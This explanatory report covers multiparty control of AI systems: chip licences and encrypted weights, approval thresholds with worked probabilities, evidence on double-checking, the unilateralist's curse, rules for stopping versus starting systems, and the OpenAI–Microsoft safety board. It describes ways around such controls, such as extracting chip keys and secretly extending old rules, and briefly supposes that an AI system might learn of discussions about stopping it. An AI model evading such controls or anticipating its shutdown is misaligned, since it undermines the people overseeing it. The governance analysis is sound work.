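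The guarantee processor could require an operating licence signed by all or a majority of a group of governments. The licence would have to expire, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a command to stop. The owner can't forge a renewal, so the governments could stop the chip by letting the licence run out.

This makes the veto slower than in the cryptographic schemes. Under a three-month licence, a government that changes its mind a week after signing has to wait almost three months for its veto to take effect. Shorter licences would reduce the wait but make it more likely that a late signature stops the chips by accident.

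Several parties could also jointly control the rules that the guarantee processor enforces, such as a limit on the size of training runs. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), gives a short program that accepts new rules once k of the listed signatories have signed them. An update can also change k or the list itself, so the report allows for different thresholds. It would make sense to set the highest threshold for changes to the list.

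Another companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers what happens when the signatories disagree. In its basic design, every signatory must approve new rules, and each set of rules expires after a period such as three months. On their own, these two requirements would let one government shut down every chip by refusing to approve the next set. A government that had secretly found a way to free its own chips from the rules could gain a great deal from such a shutdown. The design therefore lets some of the signatories, such as a majority, extend the current rules.

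If a single signature were enough for an extension, a government could sign stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. One remedy in the report is to keep each government's signing key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign conflicting versions, but the details still need research. Another option is to let chips fall back to small, harmless computations at expiry instead of shutting down.

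Locked chips control only what runs on them, so the finished weights must not leave the chips in readable form. FlexHEG devices could encrypt the weights so that only specific other devices can decrypt them. Combined with licences, this would give the three companies nearly what they wanted, except that they would consent to a period of use rather than to each run.

Keeping the weights locked may require stronger tamper protection than enforcing licences does. Ansari argues that a state with a specialised laboratory could break into individual chips but would struggle to do so thousands of times. This helps protect licensing, because each freed chip adds only a little computing power. But anyone who extracts the private key from even one chip can decrypt any weights locked to that chip and run the model on ordinary hardware. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*,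 states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

Speed is less of a problem. The same report estimates that encrypting the fast links between Nvidia H100 chips would use about 3% of their computing power, compared with slowdowns of thousands of times for BERT-Base over a long-distance connection.

### How close the locks are to working

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and classed multiparty control of training runs as speculative. This category includes several versions of the idea. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes training that starts only once all the required parties have signed, and the FlexHEG licence is similar. Ansari found no prototype of any of them.

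The rating comes from a review of published work, so it would not cover anything a company or government has built in private. Some of the parts are further along. Nvidia's H100, for example, already has a trusted execution environment and can prove which firmware it is running. On-chip metering faces similar engineering problems, and Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years before enough chips have it.

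Ansari lists four open questions: how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, how much delay the approvals would add, and what to do when a signatory doesn't answer. Delay looks like the easiest to resolve, because a computer checks a signature in well under a second, and even waiting a day for a government to sign is short compared with a training run that lasts for weeks.

It is harder to decide what should happen when a party doesn't respond. If silence counts as refusal, a severed cable or a government crisis blocks the run as a veto would. If silence counts as consent after a deadline, anyone who wants the run to proceed has a reason to stop a likely objector from answering in time. FlexHEG's majority extension keeps existing rules in force while a signatory is silent, but it doesn't settle whether a new training run may start.

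## How many must agree to act, and how many to stop

Dana, Emil and Farah approve deletions from the hospitals' shared database under a 2-of-3 rule, so at least two of them must agree to each deletion. Their institutions could instead have required approval from any one of them, or from all three. Requiring more approvals stops more harmful actions but also blocks more sound ones.

### Two kinds of mistake

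Suppose each of n approvers says yes to a certain kind of request with probability p, and they decide independently. The chance that at least k of them approve is

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

Each term of the sum is the chance that exactly j people approve. If p is 0.1, the chance that two particular people approve and the third refuses is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. There are three such pairs, so the chance that exactly two people approve is 0.027. The chance that all three approve is 0.001, so the request passes under a 2-of-3 rule 2.8% of the time.

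The table assumes that each approver accepts a harmful action with probability 0.1 and a sound one with probability 0.95. The last column also assumes that something misleads all three approvers together in 5% of harmful cases.

| Approvals needed | Sound actions that pass | Harmful actions that pass | Harmful actions that pass, with shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 99.99% | 27.1% | 30.7% |
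| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 85.7% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Requiring a second approval stops about nine in ten of the harmful actions that a 1-of-3 rule would let through, and blocks less than 1% of the sound ones. Requiring all three blocks one sound action in seven. If 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful and the approvers err independently, moving from two approvals to three stops 0.27 more harmful actions on average and blocks 134 more sound ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful action does about 500 times as much damage as wrongly refusing a sound one, which is probably true of deleting the only copy of the patient records.

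### Approvers who make the same mistake

The 0.1% in the table is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is valid only if the approvers err independently. At Bybit, every signer looked at the same false page. If something like that happens in 5% of harmful cases, unanimity lets through 5.1% of harmful actions, about fifty times the table's figure. More approvers would hardly help, since even a hundred of them would all approve in those cases.

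The best evidence on whether human checkers are independent comes from hospitals, where a second nurse often has to check a drug before the first one gives it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 (1%) got an independent one. For another 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

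For these doses, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds ratio was 0.89 (range 0.65 to 1.21), so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average. When double-checking was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower for doses nurses chose to double-check. Perhaps people check better when they see a reason to, but the nurses who chose to check may also have been more careful in other ways.

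Randomised experiments avoid this problem. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) compared single nurses with pairs in a simulated emergency. According to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, single nurses caught a dosing error 9% of the time and pairs caught it 33% of the time. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%. Two independent checks at the single nurses' rates would have caught 17% and 79%. The pairs did better, perhaps because they talked, but two-thirds of them still missed the dosing error.

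Pairs can also do much worse. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the nurses double-checked, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and missed the error. Telling the checker what to look for helps. In another simulation that ECRI lists, second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. An approval screen could similarly make Emil type the database's name before he signs.

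Nurses check many routine doses under time pressure, so these figures don't transfer directly to approvers who see two requests a month. Approvers from separate institutions may also defer to each other less than colleagues on a ward do. But if all three approvers read the same explanation from the AI agent, that explanation influences them all in the same way.

Scott Sagan argued more generally in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises Sagan's reasons. One cause may defeat several safeguards at once, people may check less carefully because others are checking too, and feeling safe may lead people to take more risks. Norman's example of careless checking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed, apparently because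 switches had been installed upside-down.

In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one alert guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards together are 84% effective, four are 76% effective and six are useless. Bunn (2004) replies in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that this result depends on the assumed numbers. If each extra guard instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, their combined effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. Bunn knew of no public data that would settle this and proposed collecting some from exercises with mock attackers. Drills for approvers could supply similar data.

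Attackers can also deliberately make several approvers fail together. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan describe the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves kidnapped both managers' families and took £26 million. About 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite involved several insiders acting together.

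### Commands that anyone can give alone

Under a 1-of-n rule, the most optimistic stakeholder decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too much action even if everybody means well. Suppose each of N stakeholders can order an action whose true value V* is negative. Each one estimates the value with a random error and gives the order if the estimate comes out above zero. If F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x, the chance that somebody gives the order is

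$$P = 1-F(-V^*)^N$$

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one stakeholder gives the harmful order 16% of the time. The chance that at least one stakeholder gives it is about 50% with four stakeholders and 82% with ten.

Vetoes have the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic stakeholder decides. If any of five stakeholders can block an action with a true value of +1, at least one does so 58% of the time. Unanimity therefore protects against harmful actions but also blocks many good ones, as the table above shows.

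Bostrom and colleagues suggest that stakeholders share what they know before anyone acts alone. Each stakeholder can also correct for the unilateralist's curse by setting a higher bar for acting. One stakeholder's order makes a difference only if nobody else would give it, and the others' reluctance is a reason to doubt that stakeholder's estimate. In an example where true values vary as much as the errors in estimating them, each stakeholder should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when there are two stakeholders, or above 1 when there are four. A majority vote is simpler, and in the paper's five-person model it does nearly as well as perfect knowledge. It reduces the chance of mistakenly taking an action worth −1 from 58% to 3%.

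These results assume that the stakeholders want the same thing and err independently. Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone dissenters have often done good, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that loyalty, conformity and the punishment of dissenters already hold back too much useful action. One of its examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Both examples are vivid successes, which people may remember better than failures. Still, a lone objector is sometimes the only person who has noticed the danger, and this matters most for the power to stop a system.

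### Easy to stop, hard to start

Critch and Krueger suggest letting any member of a diverse committee order a shutdown, provided that the system can shut down safely without much difficulty, but they don't settle on one threshold for shutdowns.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also wants stopping to be easy. He argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) that companies should treat AI models like employees with access to important systems, who can make mistakes or be compromised. One of his rules is that there should be an emergency brake that always lets an authorised person stop a model in the middle of a task (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). Inside one company, managers can discipline an employee who misuses the brake, but rival firms or states that share a system have no common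 manager to do this.

Suppose ten stakeholders can each stop a shared system, and each wrongly wants to do so on 1% of days. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, so the system halts for no good reason on about 35 days a year. Requiring a second signature nearly eliminates these stops, but how much protection it gives up depends on how easy the danger is to see:

| Signatures needed to stop | Days with a wrong stop | Dangers stopped if each holder has a 50% chance of noticing | Dangers stopped if each holder has a 10% chance of noticing |
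|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 9.6% | 99.9% | 65% |
| 2 of 10 | 0.4% | 98.9% | 26% |
| 6 of 10 | under 0.1% | 38% | under 0.1% |

Requiring two signatures to stop the system protects nearly as well as requiring one when the danger is obvious, but less than half as well when it is subtle. A majority rule is almost useless against the subtle danger, and full consensus would fail even against the obvious one 999 times in 1,000. These figures assume that the holders don't talk to each other. A holder who has seen the danger might be able to persuade others, but that takes time, and as Critch and Krueger point out, the system might learn of the discussion.

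The argument for a low threshold to stop and a high one to start is that a wrong stop usually does less harm than a wrong start. Stakeholders who wrongly stop the system have usually lost some time and can start it again, but if they wrongly start it, they may lose the patient records. The curse makes lone stops too frequent, as it does lone starts, but people can tolerate more mistakes when they can undo them. Restarting must also require the higher threshold, since otherwise anyone who wanted the system to run could immediately cancel a stop.

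### Stops that do harm

This argument fails when stopping is dangerous. If the system distributes electricity, a sudden halt could cut power to hospitals, and restarting it an hour later can't undo the consequences. For such a system, "stop" should mean switching to a simpler control program or to human operators, and the stakeholders need to keep that fallback working. Without one, a low threshold for stopping could be more dangerous than a high one.

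Critch and Krueger's worry about blackmail also applies to parties that have no formal share in the controls. In June 2026, The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms* reported that the United States had forced Anthropic to cut off worldwide access to its two flagship models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the same article, Nadella advised that organisations should be able to replace their main model easily. Having a replacement also makes a threat to shut off the main model much weaker, although it helps little if the same party can stop the replacement too.

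Some holders don't answer. If each of five holders is independently reachable 95% of the time, all five are reachable only 77% of the time, so a unanimous rule for starting often blocks the system even when nobody objects. A 4-of-5 rule can be met 98% of the time. An absent holder is more dangerous when stopping needs consensus, because the system keeps running.

Temporary stops reduce most of these problems. Suppose any of the ten holders can pause the system for two hours, but three must agree to a longer stop. At the same error rate, there would be about 37 wrong pauses a year, totaling at most 73 hours, or less than 1% of the time. One holder could pause the system repeatedly, so the rules would have to limit how often each holder can do so. Two hours may also be too short to find out what has gone wrong, and the holder who saw the problem has to convince two others before the pause ends.

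The stakeholders also need a default in case nobody votes within the two hours. Whether the system stays off or restarts, somebody has a reason to obstruct the vote, as when a signatory hasn't answered a request to approve a training run. The better default depends on what the system does. A coding agent can stay off until somebody votes, while an electricity controller may have to return to service.

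Making access revocable, as Critch and Krueger propose, allows holders who abuse their power to be removed. But if a simple majority can revoke a holder's right to stop the system, it can do so just before a risky action that the holder would have stopped. To guard against this, the stakeholders could require nearly all the other holders to agree to a removal, and rule that nobody loses the right while their own pause is in force. If pauses were limited to two hours, an abuser could delay removal only briefly.

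### The safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4, then unreleased, on Bing users in India without the board's clearance. The users didn't know about the test, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the account, which comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

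The investigation draws on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later left senior roles at OpenAI. This is substantial evidence, though some of it comes from people who had fallen out with the company's leadership. Windows Central writes that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, but these also include a claim that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to share information about the test, so the denial may not concern the test itself.

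If the account is right, the board's voting rule made no difference. Microsoft could run the model without the board's approval, so OpenAI's objection was only advisory. A 2-of-2 rule would have helped only if it had been enforced in a way Microsoft couldn't bypass, such as by servers that wouldn't load the model without OpenAI's signature. Microsoft was supplying much of the money and computing power, and it might not have accepted such a strong restriction.

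The people in India who used the search engine had no say either. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if only those able to take an action can vote on it, a majority of two out of three may approve something that millions of affected people would reject. Even a properly enforced agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft would have protected the users only as far as one company was willing to object on their behalf.

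### How much power a veto gives

Giving outsiders a veto over an important technology also gives them great power, which they may use for their own ends. The United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block most resolutions, is a discouraging precedent. Bostrom and colleagues note that the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the UN, and that more recently the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, while Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. Some of these vetoes may have reflected honest views about the common good, but others presumably served national interests.

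A firm with a veto can't make the system do anything, whereas a sole owner can both run it and withhold it. But the firm can charge for its consent. If five firms must all agree before their jointly owned model may design drugs, each can demand a large share of the profits, and one that sells a competing drug may prefer to refuse altogether. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the other four can go ahead without a firm that demands too much. That firm loses most of its bargaining power, but it also can't stop the others if it is the only one to object, even when its reason is good.

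The objection is therefore strongest against a permanent, general veto over a system that many people need. It is much weaker against a veto over a few specific actions, such as deleting records or releasing the weights, because blocking those actions leaves the rest of the system available. Vetoes over changes to the rules need particular care, because a holder can use one to keep all its other powers. If each veto expires after a year unless the other stakeholders renew it, a holder who abuses it will eventually lose it, but so may one who uses it honestly to block something popular.
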